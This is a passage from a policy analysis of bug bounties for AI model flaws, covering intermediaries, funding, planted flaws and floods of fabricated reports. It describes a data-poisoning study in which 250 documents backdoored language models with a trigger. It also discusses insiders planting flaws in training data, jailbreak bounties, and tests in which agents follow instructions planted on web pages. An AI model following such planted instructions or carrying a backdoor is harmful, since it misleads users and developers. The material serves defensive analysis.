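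| If the developer never fixes the flaw | A model flaw may stay secret | Publication with limited detail |

Trend Micro's customers received protection an average of more than 90 days before the software maker's fix in 2024, according to *About TrendAI™ Zero Day Initiative™ (ZDI)*. Trend Micro reported an average of more than 70 days for 2023. Trend Micro (2025) promoted this head start when it announced the initiative's 20th anniversary, quoting its chief operating officer as saying that nobody else in the industry could protect customers so far in advance.

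Trend Micro has less to sell if software makers fix flaws quickly. The 120-day deadline limits this conflict because it pressures software makers and Trend Micro rarely grants extensions. Trend Micro also pays more for flaws in critical software that its own customers use, so software that matters mainly to other people may get less attention.

Whether the head start harms other users depends on what the finder would have done otherwise. If she would have told the software maker directly, other users wait about as long for the fix and lose little, provided the filters don't reveal the flaw. If she would have sold the flaw to criminals or never looked for it, other users gain a fix they might not have had. Selling early protection is therefore probably good for other users on balance, as long as the software maker hears about the flaw no later than the customers. The Zero Day Initiative's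 policy meets this condition, but 0DIN's terms don't guarantee it.

The case is weaker for jailbreaks. A company can use a filter to stop a prompt injection from stealing its data, because the attacker has to get through that company's system. But someone who wants instructions for a weapon can choose any product that lacks the filter, and most of the people at risk didn't buy the filter. An intermediary that earns its money by selling protection therefore has little commercial reason to pay well for such a jailbreak. 0DIN's prices are consistent with this, although the large supply of jailbreaks could also explain them.

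### Public money, donations and pooled funds

A publicly funded coordinator such as CERT/CC can stay in business without pleasing developers, but it needs the support of its government, which might prefer to keep a powerful jailbreak for its own intelligence services or to publicise flaws in foreign models first. CERT/CC's notes on Kuszmar's methods show no such bias, since they named American and Chinese products together.

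Philanthropy could pay for reports of flaws that neither developers nor security customers want to buy. A large foundation could afford the trial that Levermore proposed. The foundation would decide which kinds of flaws to reward reports of, and it might give catastrophic misuse priority over everyday harm to users. If it had investments in an AI company, it would also have a financial interest in avoiding bad news about that company.

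In a pooled fund, several companies contribute and no single company controls whether a finder gets paid. HackerOne ran such a fund for open-source software, the Internet Bug Bounty, with money from software companies. It had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, about 80% to people who found flaws and 20% to fixing them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. HackerOne paused the payouts because AI had made flaws easier to find and the projects could not keep up with the repairs.

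The volunteers who maintain Node.js, a widely used tool for running web applications, had relied on the fund since 2016 and had no budget of their own. They still accept reports through HackerOne but no longer pay for them, as they explained in Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*. The fund protected finders from the interests of any one company, but when it stopped, every project that depended on it lost its rewards at once. Large AI developers can better afford repairs than volunteers can, so a pooled fund for AI flaws could spend more of its money on finders. It would still need contributions that members can't withdraw after an embarrassing report.

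### Which safeguards are in use?

GitHub (2026) has already replaced its reward ranges with a fixed amount for each severity level: $250 for low, $2,000 for medium, $5,000 for high and $10,000 for critical. This leaves less room for argument, but GitHub can still pay discretionary bonuses, and it saves $5,000 if it rates a critical flaw as high. A fixed subscription fee already separates the platform's income from individual decisions, but the client can still leave when the subscription expires, so the platform has a reason to please the client. Longer contracts would weaken this incentive.

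Escrow would prevent a developer from refusing to pay after losing a dispute. The developer would deposit the reward money with a third party before the programme opened, and the third party would release it once a report met the agreed conditions. No major AI developer appears to use escrow for its bounty. Escrow wouldn't have prevented the Uber payment, because Uber was eager to pay.

Intermediaries already publish some statistics. The Zero Day Initiative lists flaws it has reported but not yet made public, with the software maker's name and the date it was notified, so outsiders can see which makers are slow. HackerOne has published how often it sides with finders in mediation, but not for each client. If it published each client's acceptance rate and typical reward, finders could avoid the worst programmes, but the clients with the worst figures would have the most reason to object.

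No AI bounty yet offers binding appeal to an outside panel. Such a panel would need its own funding. If developers paid it for each case, it would have a reason to please the developers with the most disputes. If the loser paid, few finders could risk an appeal. A flat annual contribution from every developer would avoid both problems, as long as developers couldn't choose the panel's members.

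## Could people create flaws in order to collect the bounty?

Someone who helps build an AI model could plant a flaw in it and have a friend report it to collect the bounty. People have run similar schemes outside AI, and simple arithmetic suggests that very large bounties would make this much more tempting. An intermediary can make planting flaws riskier by checking who receives the money and delaying payment. But it usually can't tell where a flaw came from, because the developer has the training records.

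### Rats in Hanoi, cobras in India

In 1902, rats that might carry plague had spread through Hanoi's new French sewers, and the colonial authorities wanted to get rid of them. Sewer workers went on strike rather than hunt the rats, so the authorities offered the public a few cents for each rat tail delivered to a police station. In *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, Franceschini interviewed the historian Michael Vann, who found the daily totals in a French archive. They rose from a few hundred rats to between 7,000 and 14,000 on many days, and once passed 20,000. After three months, the authorities discovered that people were farming rats, cutting off their tails, and letting them go to breed. Smugglers were also bringing rats into the city from all over the surrounding region of Tonkin.

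A tail proved that someone had caught a rat, but not that the rat was dead or had come from the sewers. Similarly, a flaw report can prove that a flaw exists without showing how it got there.

The evidence is poor for the better-known story that people in British India bred cobras to collect a government bounty. Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* traces it to an allegation in an 1873 newspaper, whose writer doubted it because wild snakes were so plentiful. In 1887, naturalists told the government of Bombay that breeding snakes in confinement for the reward was "highly improbable". The society, an Indian snake rescue organisation, found no record from the time of a breeding operation or a prosecution.

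Fear that people would breed snakes for the reward still influenced policy. In 1877, the government of Bombay argued against higher rewards because they would "put a premium on breeding" snakes, although it cited no case of anyone doing so. Joseph Fayrer, a senior medical official, later objected that venomous snakes take too long to grow for breeding them to be profitable. AI bounties raise the same question of whether creating the problem would be profitable, and a developer that kept its rewards low purely out of suspicion would repeat Bombay's mistake.

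The naturalists thought the rumour probably came from people who collected snake eggs and kept them until they hatched, so that they could claim the reward if the snakes were venomous. An employee of an AI company could do something similar, but less innocent, with an accidental flaw. Instead of fixing it, she could tell a friend, who could then claim the bounty. This would take her almost no effort, and anyone who investigated the flaw would find only an honest mistake.

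### Who could plant a flaw in a model?

Employees have the best access, but they need an outside partner to send in the report. Several other people could also plant a flaw:

| Person | What they can change | What might expose them |
|---|---|---|
| Employee with an outside partner | Code, training data or safeguards | Internal change records, payments between the partners |
| Data contractor | The training examples they write or label | Records of who supplied each example |
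| Contributor to an open dataset or code base | Public files that the developer later uses | The public history of changes |
| Someone who alters an open model | Their own copy of the model | A comparison with the official release |

Planting a flaw may not take much material. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 250 poisoned documents could compromise models of up to 13 billion parameters, however much clean data they trained on. The poisoning only made the models produce gibberish in response to a trigger, a flaw unlikely to earn a large bounty. In another experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a planted behaviour, so whoever plants a flaw can't be sure it will last until someone reports it.

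Souly and colleagues also noted that developers often use outside contractors to gather data for fine-tuning, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds. An attacker could infiltrate these contractors, though there is less research on how hard this would be than on tampering with public web pages.

Flaws that someone creates by altering an open model are the easiest to catch. An intermediary can download the official release and test for the reported flaw without the developer's help. If the flaw appears only in the finder's copy, it doesn't qualify for a bounty.

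Some legitimate tests look a little like planting a flaw. Mara might put a malicious instruction on her own web page to show that an AI agent follows it. She planted the instruction, but the flaw she is reporting is the agent's tendency to follow such instructions, which existed before her test.

### When does planting pay?

Suppose that Leo, a contractor who writes training examples, plants a flaw and his friend Nina reports it. B is the bounty, and a is the chance that the developer accepts the report and pays. t is the chance that someone traces the flaw to them before payment, and L is what they would then lose, including fines, legal fees and future earnings. Planting the flaw costs them c.

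They bear the cost c whatever happens. If nobody traces the flaw, which has a probability of 1 − t, they receive aB on average. If someone does trace it, they get no bounty and lose L. Their expected gain is

(1 − t)aB − tL − c

This is above zero, so planting pays on average, when

t < (aB − c) ÷ (aB + L)

With a = 0.6, c = $1,000 and L = $200,000, the threshold for a $25,000 bounty is

(15,000 − 1,000) ÷ (15,000 + 200,000) ≈ 0.065

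Leo and Nina would therefore gain on average only if the chance of tracing were below about 6.5%. For a $1 million bounty, the threshold is 599,000 ÷ 800,000, or about 75%. The same assumptions give these results for other bounties:

| Bounty | Where the amount comes from | Planting pays if the chance of tracing is below |
|---|---|---|
| $250 | Minimum in OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Never pays |
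| $7,500 | Maximum in the same programme | 1.7% |
| $25,000 | OpenAI's original offer for a universal jailbreak | 6.5% |
| $35,000 | Anthropic's maximum for a universal jailbreak | 9.0% |
| $100,000 | OpenAI's top base reward for a security flaw | 23% |
| $172,000 | The same reward with all bonuses | 34% |
| $1,000,000 | The top of the range Levermore suggested | 75% |

The values of a, c and L are illustrative, and the real ones could be very different. With any similar values, though, a modest chance of being traced would deter people from planting flaws to collect most current jailbreak bounties, but would be far too small to deter them from doing so for a million-dollar bounty.

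Million-dollar bounties already exist outside AI. Apple has offered up to $1 million, according to *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, an economic study of bug bounties. Immunefi's *Armor Bugfix Review* describes a bounty from Armor, a cryptocurrency project, that was worth $1.5 million when a finder reported a critical flaw.

Harsher penalties can't easily make up for a bigger bounty. To bring the threshold for a $1 million bounty back down to 6.5%, L would have to rise from $200,000 to about $8.6 million. Few people have that much to lose, so the developer would have to improve its chance of tracing the flaw or offer a smaller bounty.

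### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that nobody pays the bounty if someone traces the flaw. In practice, an investigation might succeed only after Nina has received the money and spent it. If the pair always keep the bounty, their expected gain becomes

aB − tL − c

For a $25,000 bounty, the threshold rises only from 6.5% to 7%. For a $1 million bounty, planting a flaw is profitable even if the developer is certain to trace it eventually. The pair would expect $600,000 from the bounty and lose $201,000 in penalties and costs, for a gain of $399,000. The prospect of prison might still deter them if L understates how bad it would be, but the result is a strong argument for delaying large payments.

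Reputation is part of L, the finder's loss if caught. An established finder who is caught may lose years of future income, while someone with a new anonymous account may lose only the account. If L is zero, planting a flaw for a $25,000 bounty pays unless the chance of being traced is above 93%. Identity checks deter cheating partly because they give finders something to lose.

Planting flaws repeatedly is riskier than doing it once. With a 5% chance of being traced each time, the pair would gain an average of $3,250 from each flaw planted for a $25,000 bounty. But they would have only a 60% chance of planting ten flaws without being caught, and the discovery of one might lead investigators to the others. A cautious cheat might do best to plant a single flaw for the largest bounty possible. A record of past reports does little to catch someone who cheats only once.

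Two partners also have more to lose than one. If Leo and Nina each stand to lose $200,000, their combined L is $400,000, and the threshold for a $25,000 bounty falls from 6.5% to 3.4%. Each must trust the other not to confess or demand a larger share. An insider who can submit the report under a false identity avoids this problem.

The formula also treats the bounty as the only way to profit. Leo might be able to sell a working flaw to criminals, in which case he would have a reason to plant one even if nobody paid bounties. And most people who could plant a flaw would never consider it, whatever the expected gain, so the threshold measures the incentive but doesn't predict how many people would act on it.

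### Has anyone done it?

A close parallel comes from software repair. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Siemens Contract Employee Gets Jail Time for Intentionally Damaging Computers* (2019), David Tinley, a contractor for Siemens in Pennsylvania, hid "logic bombs" in programs he had designed for the company. The logic bombs made the programs malfunction after a certain date, and Siemens, not knowing the cause, called him in to fix the programs. This went on from about 2014 until May 2016.

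SecurityWeek reported that the programs were spreadsheets for managing orders and that Siemens paid Tinley for the repairs. Siemens discovered the logic bombs when Tinley was out of town and had to give its staff the password. Signorini reported in *Harrison City man sentenced to federal prison, probation in logic bomb case* that the malfunctions had occurred about every three months. Tinley's lawyer said the code was meant to display messages when employees used the programs incorrectly. Tinley pleaded guilty to intentionally damaging a protected computer. He received six months in prison and a $7,500 fine, and paid $42,000 in restitution.

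The scheme lasted as long as the person who created the fault was the only one investigating it. Someone other than the original author should therefore investigate the cause of a reported flaw. Tinley's fine and restitution also give a rough check on the loss, L. They came to $49,500, about a quarter of the $200,000 in the example, although this leaves out his time in prison and any lost work. With a loss of only $49,500, the threshold for a $25,000 bounty would be 22%.

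The temptation is greater in cryptocurrency because bounties can be very large and finders can be anonymous. An opinion column on cryptonewz (2024) warned that a project's programmers might leave bugs in place, or introduce critical ones, and have an anonymous friend report them. It noted that some blockchain programmes pay without checking identities. The column described this as a temptation, not as something that had happened.

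A July 2026 submission to an audit contest on CodeHawks (2026), a site where people look for flaws in blockchain code, described a similar weakness in a system that rewards good-faith attackers. Investors deposit money in a pool linked to the security of a piece of code. The code's creator could insert a flaw, exploit it, and claim the entire pool as a bounty, and the moderator might not be able to tell the creator from an honest finder. This submission too described a possible theft rather than one that had happened.

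None of these examples involves an AI model, and no AI case is well known. If people often planted flaws clumsily, some cases would probably have become public. Planting could still happen without the public knowing, because a report of a successfully planted flaw looks like an honest report, developers rarely publish the cause of a flaw, and private jailbreak programmes bind finders to secrecy.

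The lack of cases is also weak evidence about future bounties. The average reward in OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty was recently $250, too little to make planting flaws worthwhile under the assumptions above. If larger rewards lead people to plant flaws, the problem may not have had time to appear. In his report for Rethink Priorities, Levermore suggested large prizes, but his summary of the main risks of AI bounties covers only leaks and dangerous outputs, not planted flaws.

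### Which counter-measures need an outsider?

A developer can take most precautions against planted flaws without an intermediary. An outsider is most useful when the task requires information about several developers or when someone has to check the developer's own staff:

| Counter-measure | Can the developer do it alone? | What an outsider can add |
|---|---|---|
| Barring staff and contractors | Yes, if it knows who the finder is | Checking names without revealing the finder to the developer |
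| Identity and payment checks | Yes | Linking accounts used with different developers |
| Conflict declarations | Yes | A record that neither side can alter |
| Root-cause review before payment | Yes, and only it has the full records | A check that the review took place and was fair |
| Delayed or recoverable payment | Yes, if finders trust it to pay later | Holding the money |
| Comparing a finder's reports across clients | No | The comparison itself |
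| Random audits | Only partly, since it would be checking its own staff | Choosing the cases and examining the evidence |

The obvious first step is to ban staff and contractors from collecting bounties, but that wouldn't stop Leo, because Nina doesn't work for the developer. Enforcing the ban also requires a complete list of contractors. If the developer hires a data company that hires Leo through another firm, his name may not appear in the developer's records.

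Identity checks show who sent the report, and payment checks can reveal who benefits from it. When a HackerOne employee resubmitted other people's reports for money, payment companies helped confirm that the bounties had gone to a bank account connected with the employee, according to Dark Reading's *HackerOne Employee Fired for Stealing and Selling Bug Reports for Personal Gain*. These checks won't reveal whether the recipient later shares the money with a friend in cash.

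In a conflict declaration, Nina would have to say whether she knows anyone who worked on the model. She could lie, but a false statement would make it easier for the developer to recover the bounty and to prove that she hadn't just forgotten to mention Leo. The question has to be fairly narrow, because many honest AI researchers have friends at the large developers, and a rule excluding them all would lose some of the best finders.

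In a root-cause review, the developer works out how the flaw arose before paying the bounty. For ordinary software, the change history often shows who wrote the faulty lines and when. A flaw in a model may have no single cause, so a review could take weeks and still find nothing. Developers could reasonably reserve full reviews for reports that would earn large bounties.

An odd-looking prompt isn't proof of cheating. A finder who reports a meaningless string of characters may have learned it from the person who planted it, but automated search methods also produce strings like this. The developer can ask for the finder's notes and earlier failed attempts. Because most finders are honest, even an accurate review will wrongly accuse many of them. Suppose 5 of 1,000 reports concern planted flaws, and a review flags 80% of these and 2% of the honest ones. It would flag 4 planted flaws and about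 20 honest reports, so only about one in six accusations would be correct.

Delaying payment gives the developer time to investigate while it can still withhold the money. The delay mostly burdens honest finders, who may need the money for rent. A developer could reduce this burden by paying part of a large bounty immediately and the rest after several months. The second part should be held in escrow and released automatically unless the developer produces evidence that the flaw was planted.

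Armor's $1.5 million bounty consisted of the project's own tokens, which Immunefi described as "mostly vested". Vesting usually means that the recipient gains full control of the tokens gradually. A finder who has to wait for tokens has a reason not to damage the project, since a scandal could make the tokens worthless. But honest finders also bear the risk that the token's price will fall, and this would be an odd way to pay someone for finding a flaw in a chatbot.

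Some rules limit how often people can collect money for related flaws. Wordfence, which runs a bounty programme for flaws in WordPress plugins, pays no further bounty for a bypass of the fix to a flaw reported through the programme until at least ten more versions have come out. This makes it less profitable for a programmer to write a deliberately weak fix and have a partner report the bypass. The same rule would be risky for AI models, because fixes for jailbreaks are often incomplete for innocent reasons, and developers need to hear about the gaps.

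Comparing reports across clients is the only measure in the table that a developer cannot carry out alone. If Nina repeatedly found serious flaws at companies that used the same data contractor, a hosted platform could notice the pattern, while each company would see only one good report. But specialists also report similar flaws at similar companies, so the pattern would probably justify no more than a closer look. Platforms use some of the same information against fabricated and low-quality reports, which are a much more common problem than planted flaws.

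Auditing a random sample of reports can deter people from planting flaws. If an auditor examines 20% of paid reports and would trace half of the planted flaws among them, the chance of tracing a planted flaw is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. This exceeds the threshold for a $25,000 or $35,000 bounty, but not for a $100,000 one. Auditing every report above $100,000 would raise the chance for those reports to 50%, which is enough to deter planting for $172,000 but not for $1 million.

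### Why tracing depends on the developer

To trace a planted flaw, investigators have to discover that it was deliberate, identify who planted it, and connect that person to the finder. If each step succeeds half the time once the previous one has succeeded, the chance of tracing the flaw is 12.5%. In the example, that would deter someone from planting a flaw for a $35,000 bounty, but not for a $100,000 one.

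An intermediary can help mainly with the last step, because it knows the finder's identity and where the money went. For the earlier steps, investigators need the training data, records of who supplied it, older versions of the model, and the history of changes to its safeguards. A hosted platform normally has none of these, so it can reproduce Nina's report without learning that Leo was involved.

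Even the developer may not have adequate records. If the relevant text came from the public web, its author could be anonymous, and the developer may not have recorded when it copied the page. Training also doesn't produce a record of which documents caused which behaviour. Good records of data sources would therefore deter planting more than most changes to a bounty programme would.

Developers don't always have a reason to investigate closely whether a flaw was planted. Proof that an employee planted it could embarrass a company more than the flaw itself, and paying a $25,000 bounty may be cheaper than investigating. But a developer that wants to avoid paying Mara could claim that her jailbreak was planted and cite trade secrets to withhold its evidence. She would have no practical way to prove otherwise.

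An independent judge could deal with both problems if the developer agreed in advance to give the judge the relevant records. The appeal panel that Cattell and colleagues proposed could hear accusations of planting as well as disputes about validity. The developer should have to prove any accusation of planting, because it has the records and Mara doesn't.

Who pays the bounty also affects how carefully a developer investigates. A developer that pays the bounty itself loses money on every planted flaw. When an independent buyer or a pooled fund pays, the developer loses much less, and a dishonest one could plant flaws in its own product and share the reward. The weakness described on CodeHawks is an example, because the code's creator would be taking the investors' money. A large AI developer is unlikely to risk its reputation for one of 0DIN's $15,000 rewards, but the maintainers of a small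 open model might be more tempted. An intermediary that pays from its own funds should therefore ask for access to development records before paying a large bounty.

### The developer's own temptations

A developer could also leave easy-to-find flaws in a model on purpose so that its bounty programme looks successful. If finders quickly report 50 minor flaws and the developer fixes all of them, it can announce impressive figures with little effort. Outsiders would find it hard to tell this from an honest programme that found 50 unexpected problems.

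The organisers of the OLMo bounty made the model card easy to disprove, which was reasonable for an event meant to try out a new kind of flaw reporting. A company would mislead people if it did the same and then presented the results as evidence that its product is safe.

An intermediary could discourage this by collecting a confidential list of the flaws the developer already knows about before the programme opens. It could later publish how many paid reports concerned flaws on the list. The list would also protect finders from a developer that falsely claims it already knew about a flaw. A developer could leave flaws off the list, but its staff would be falsifying a record that an auditor might later compare with internal documents.

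A more ordinary temptation is to cut internal testing because outsiders are doing some of the work. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* analyses this with a mathematical model in which a company and a group of hackers compete to find one vulnerability. Each party's chance of finding it first is

its own effort ÷ (the total effort of all parties + d)

where d represents the difficulty of finding the vulnerability. The company chooses a reward before the search begins. Some hackers search only because of the reward, and others would have attacked the company but now prefer to be paid. A third group attacks anyway, because an attack is worth more to them than the reward.

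In this model, a bounty gives the company two reasons to put less effort into finding the flaw itself. The company is less likely to find the flaw first when more people are looking, and it loses less if a hacker does, because many hackers will now report it. The remaining attackers may work harder because they face less competition from the company. The study proves that the chance of a successful attack still falls in the model.

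For example, suppose d is 10, the company's effort is 30 and the attackers' effort is 10. The attackers' chance of finding the flaw first is 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. With a bounty, the company cuts its effort to 20, the attackers raise theirs to 12, and honest finders add 30, so the attackers' chance falls to 12 ÷ 72, or about 17%. If honest finders had added only 5, it would have been 12 ÷ 47, or about 26%, so a company that cuts its testing too far can end up less secure.

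In the model, a company still tests enough for security to improve, because it doesn't have to pay bounties for flaws it finds itself. But real companies may misjudge how much work outsiders will do, especially for a new kind of flaw.

The result also depends on assumptions that fit AI systems poorly. In the model, the vulnerability exists from the start, so nobody can plant one. The model also assumes that the company fixes a flaw as soon as it learns of it, at no cost, and bears the full loss from an attack. But if a jailbreak helps someone build a weapon, most of the harm falls on people outside the company, so the company has less reason to keep up its own testing than the model implies.

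The study finds that a company tends to test less than would be best for society when it is much better than outsiders at finding flaws. This could apply to a developer with full access to its model and logs, though outsiders may be better at inventing jailbreaks. The study also finds that companies tend to set bounties too low because they ignore some of the benefits to others. Higher bounties would correct this but would also make planting flaws more attractive, an effect the study's model leaves out.

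There is little real-world evidence on whether companies substitute bounties for their own security work. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* reports that major breaches at firms with bounties fell from nine in 2019 to eight during the COVID-19 outbreak, while those at other firms rose from 71 to 97. These figures don't suggest that companies with bounties had neglected their security, but a difference of one breach means little, and companies that run bounties differ from others in many ways.

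Bounties for AI models may not be able to replace expert testing. According to Rethink Priorities, one researcher told Levermore that OpenAI's ChatGPT Feedback Contest had produced fewer valuable examples than internal testing and independent audits, and had revealed no new kinds of failure. The researcher mainly blamed how OpenAI had set up the contest. Levermore saw bounties as a backup to audits and other expert testing.

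A hosted platform could require developers to show that they had tested a model thoroughly before opening a bounty, which the NCSC and AISI already recommend for safeguards. But the platform would lose business by turning away a developer that wants to use a bounty as a cheap substitute for that testing.

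## How do intermediaries cope with fabricated and mass-produced reports?

Planting a flaw requires access to a model or its training data. It is much easier to send many reports without checking whether the flaws in them are real, and hope that one earns a bounty. Platforms had this problem long before chatbots could write the reports. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) reports that Bugcrowd's public programmes marked 34.5% of submissions invalid between January 2013 and June 2015. HackerOne put the figure at 54% for the period before it began to tackle the problem in 2015.

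### Why finders don't check their reports

Laszka and colleagues built a mathematical model of the problem. A finder spends time t searching and discovers D(t) possible flaws, of which a share Φ are real. She can spend more time, v, checking them, which settles I(v) of the cases. She drops those that turn out to be false and reports everything else, including whatever she hasn't checked. She therefore sends Φ × D(t) valid reports and (1 − Φ) × (D(t) − I(v)) invalid ones. If the bounty is b and her time is worth W per hour, her gain is

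b × Φ × D(t) − W × (t + v)

In this formula, time spent checking lowers her payoff without changing the bounties she earns. Her best choice is therefore not to check at all (v = 0), and the organisation pays to process all her mistakes.

Laszka and colleagues compared three remedies. A programme can accept reports only from finders with a good enough record, limit how many reports each finder may send, or deduct money for each invalid report. In an example where some finders are better at checking than others, the best version of the record requirement raised the organisation's net benefit by 31%, the best limit by 13% and the best deduction by 52%. The deduction did best because each finder could decide how much checking was worthwhile for her. The limit was the riskiest remedy because a badly chosen one could leave the organisation worse off than having no rule.

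The percentages depend on invented inputs, such as the assumption that only 20% of discoveries are real. But HackerOne did introduce the first two remedies, and said they cut invalid reports to about 25%.

### The flood of 2025 and 2026

AI then made it possible to write plausible reports with almost no effort. The best-documented case is curl, a free tool for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and televisions. HackerOne hosted curl's bounty from April 2019, and the Internet Bug Bounty, the pooled fund for open-source software, paid the rewards. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, reported in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that finders earned over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. He wrote that more than 15% of reports used to identify real vulnerabilities, but the share fell below 5% in 2025.

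*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes a curl team of seven people who received three or four reports a week. Assessing a report took between a few hours and several days and usually occupied more than one member. At a 5% success rate, the team had to assess 20 reports, more than five weeks' worth, for each real vulnerability. Curl ended its bug bounty on 31 January 2026.

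The large platforms also reported sharp increases. The figures below come from Ng's *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (2026), Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, Kommersant's *Баги от ума* (2026) and Help Net Security's interview with HackerOne's Kara Sprague.

| Platform | Volume of reports | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Bugcrowd | More than quadrupled in three weeks of March 2026 | Mostly false or low-quality |
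| HackerOne | 2.8 times the level of January 2025; up 22% in the third quarter of 2026 alone | Valid reports at 1.9 times the level of January 2025 |
| Immunefi | Up 136% on the year in the first nine months of 2026 | Not given |
| HackenProof | About 6,100 a month in the third quarter of 2026, 2.4 times the figure for December 2025 | Not given |
| Standoff Bug Bounty (Russia) | 18,400 in the first nine months of 2026, 126% more than in all of 2025 | Accepted reports up 48% on the year |

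The valid share of reports fell by about a third, according to HackerOne's figures. Part of that fall may be temporary, since Sprague said a growing share of reports was still waiting for more information or a decision. But the number of valid reports nearly doubled, so a programme that turned away the extra reports would have lost many real findings.

HackerOne paused new submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty from 27 March 2026 but did not suspend its customers' bounties. The fund stopped because finders were reporting more real flaws than projects could repair, whereas curl had stopped paying because too few reports were real.

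The curl project dealt with both fabricated and mass-produced reports within a few months. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that fabricated reports were no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15–16% of them were real vulnerabilities again. Maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend, though he called his poll unscientific. In his weekly note of 24 October, Stenberg (2026) counted about 10 new reports a day.

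According to Ng, several platforms date the change to February 2026, when more capable models such as Claude Opus 4.6 appeared. But fabricated reports have not disappeared everywhere. Kommersant reported that Google stopped accepting reports about its open-source code in early October because automated reports were increasing and the vast majority of them were invalid. Google paid for reports and curl no longer did, which may partly explain the difference.

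### Are reports about AI models any better?

Most of these figures concern ordinary software. In October 2025, HackerOne said that prompt injection flaws had risen by 540%, according to SC Media's *HackerOne bug bounties increase* (2025), and it later reported the 222% rise in valid AI reports. Neither figure shows how many invalid reports arrived alongside the valid ones. Bugcrowd, which hosts OpenAI's open bounties, had one of the steepest increases, but Computing didn't report how much of it reached OpenAI.

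Jailbreaks are probably easier to mass-produce than software bugs. Mara could ask a chatbot to rewrite her museum-catalogue prompt in 100 ways, and many of the versions would work. Testing would not filter those out, so the platform would have to recognise them as duplicates, which is the step where it has the least information.

Anthropic and OpenAI avoid much of the problem by admitting only approved applicants to their jailbreak programmes, but this also keeps out skilled finders they have never heard of.

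### When does a guess pay?

Suppose a report costs s to write, has a probability p of being valid, and earns a reward B if it is. The finder also pays a deposit D, which she loses if the report is invalid. Sending the report pays on average when

pB > s + (1 − p)D

which is the same as

p > (s + D) ÷ (B + D)

If writing a report takes an evening worth $100 and the reward is $1,000, a finder who pays no deposit needs a 10% chance of success to break even. If AI cuts the writing cost to $5, she needs only 0.5%. A guess with a 2% chance then earns $20 on average for $5 of effort.

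With a $50 deposit, the same guess still earns $20 on average but costs $5 + 0.98 × $50 = $54, so submitting it loses money. A finding with a 30% chance of earning the bounty earns $300 on average and costs $5 + 0.7 × $50 = $40, so it is still worth submitting.

A deposit also gives her a reason to check, which was missing from the basic model by Laszka and colleagues. If a check reliably shows whether the flaw is real, it saves her the writing cost and the deposit whenever the flaw is false. It is therefore worth paying up to

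(1 − p) × (s + D)

for the check. For the 30% finding, that is $38.50 with the deposit and only $3.50 without it.

The right deposit depends on the reward. The table gives the lowest chance of success at which a report pays, with a writing cost of $5:

| Reward | No charge | $50 deposit, returned if valid | $50 charge, never returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 5% | 37% | 55% |
| $250 | 2% | 18% | 22% |
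| $1,000 | 0.5% | 5.2% | 5.5% |
| $35,000 | 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.16% |

A $50 deposit would barely discourage people from submitting guesses for Anthropic's top reward of $35,000. To deter a guess with a 2% chance of winning it, the deposit would have to exceed $709. An honest finder with a 30% chance would still gain on average, but she would have a 70% chance of losing the deposit, which many students and finders in poorer countries can't risk.

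The calculation treats all invalid reports alike. According to *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026), Cantina, a platform for blockchain code, keeps deposits only for spam and low-effort AI reports and returns them when it rejects a report made in good faith. If Cantina kept half the deposits on invalid reports, the threshold for a $1,000 reward would fall from 5.2% to 2.9%, which is still high enough to deter the 2% guess. People who make honest mistakes get their deposits back under this policy, but somebody has to judge whether a mistake was honest. Cantina keeps the forfeited deposits, so it gains a little money whenever it decides that a report was spam.

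Firedancer, which makes software for the Solana cryptocurrency network, avoids this conflict. Ng reported that since October 2026, finders who want a bounty have had to destroy one SOL, the network's currency, for each report. Nobody receives the money, so nobody profits from a rejection. But the charge applies equally to valid reports, and to duplicates by finders who could not have known that someone else was first. As the table shows, such a charge matters little when the reward is large but can make it pointless to report a small, real flaw.

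Stenberg rejected an entrance fee for curl because he expected international payments and refund disputes to create more work, and he thought a fee would exclude some people with real findings. A deposit is most practical for a platform that already handles payments for many programmes.

### Whom do the other remedies shut out?

In the third quarter of 2026, HackerOne began requiring finders to verify their identity before submitting reports. This makes bans harder to evade, though it doesn't establish that a report is true. Bugcrowd has permanently banned people for mass-submitting low-effort reports since March, and without identity checks they could open new accounts. The checks exclude finders in some countries, as Oyama and colleagues noted, and can deter anyone who needs anonymity.

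A cap on submissions forces finders to choose their best reports. Immunefi limits new finders to one report every 24 hours until one of their reports earns money. However, a finder who submitted one report a day, each with a 2% chance of being paid, would have a 45% chance of at least one paid report within 30 days, which would lift the cap.

Stricter caps can block serious findings. Apple limits the number of reports a finder can send and imposes a 30-day waiting period. According to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*, which cites the Financial Times, the Italian start-up Bynario used ChatGPT to find a flaw that could give an attacker full control of a Mac, but Apple had blocked it from submitting more reports. Finders can ask Apple for a larger quota, but Apple contacted Bynario only after the block. Bynario's chief executive, who had an interest in a high figure,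 estimated that the flaw was worth $100,000 to $200,000 on the black market. A separate route for urgent reports would reduce the risk of missing such flaws, though people who send junk reports would try to use it too.

Minimum reputation scores are hardest on newcomers. Node.js set a minimum HackerOne signal, a type of reputation score, of 1.0 (*New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*, 2026). Since 19 February, people without a score have had to contact the project's security staff on Slack instead. A small daily allowance of reports would let newcomers build the record they need to meet a minimum score.

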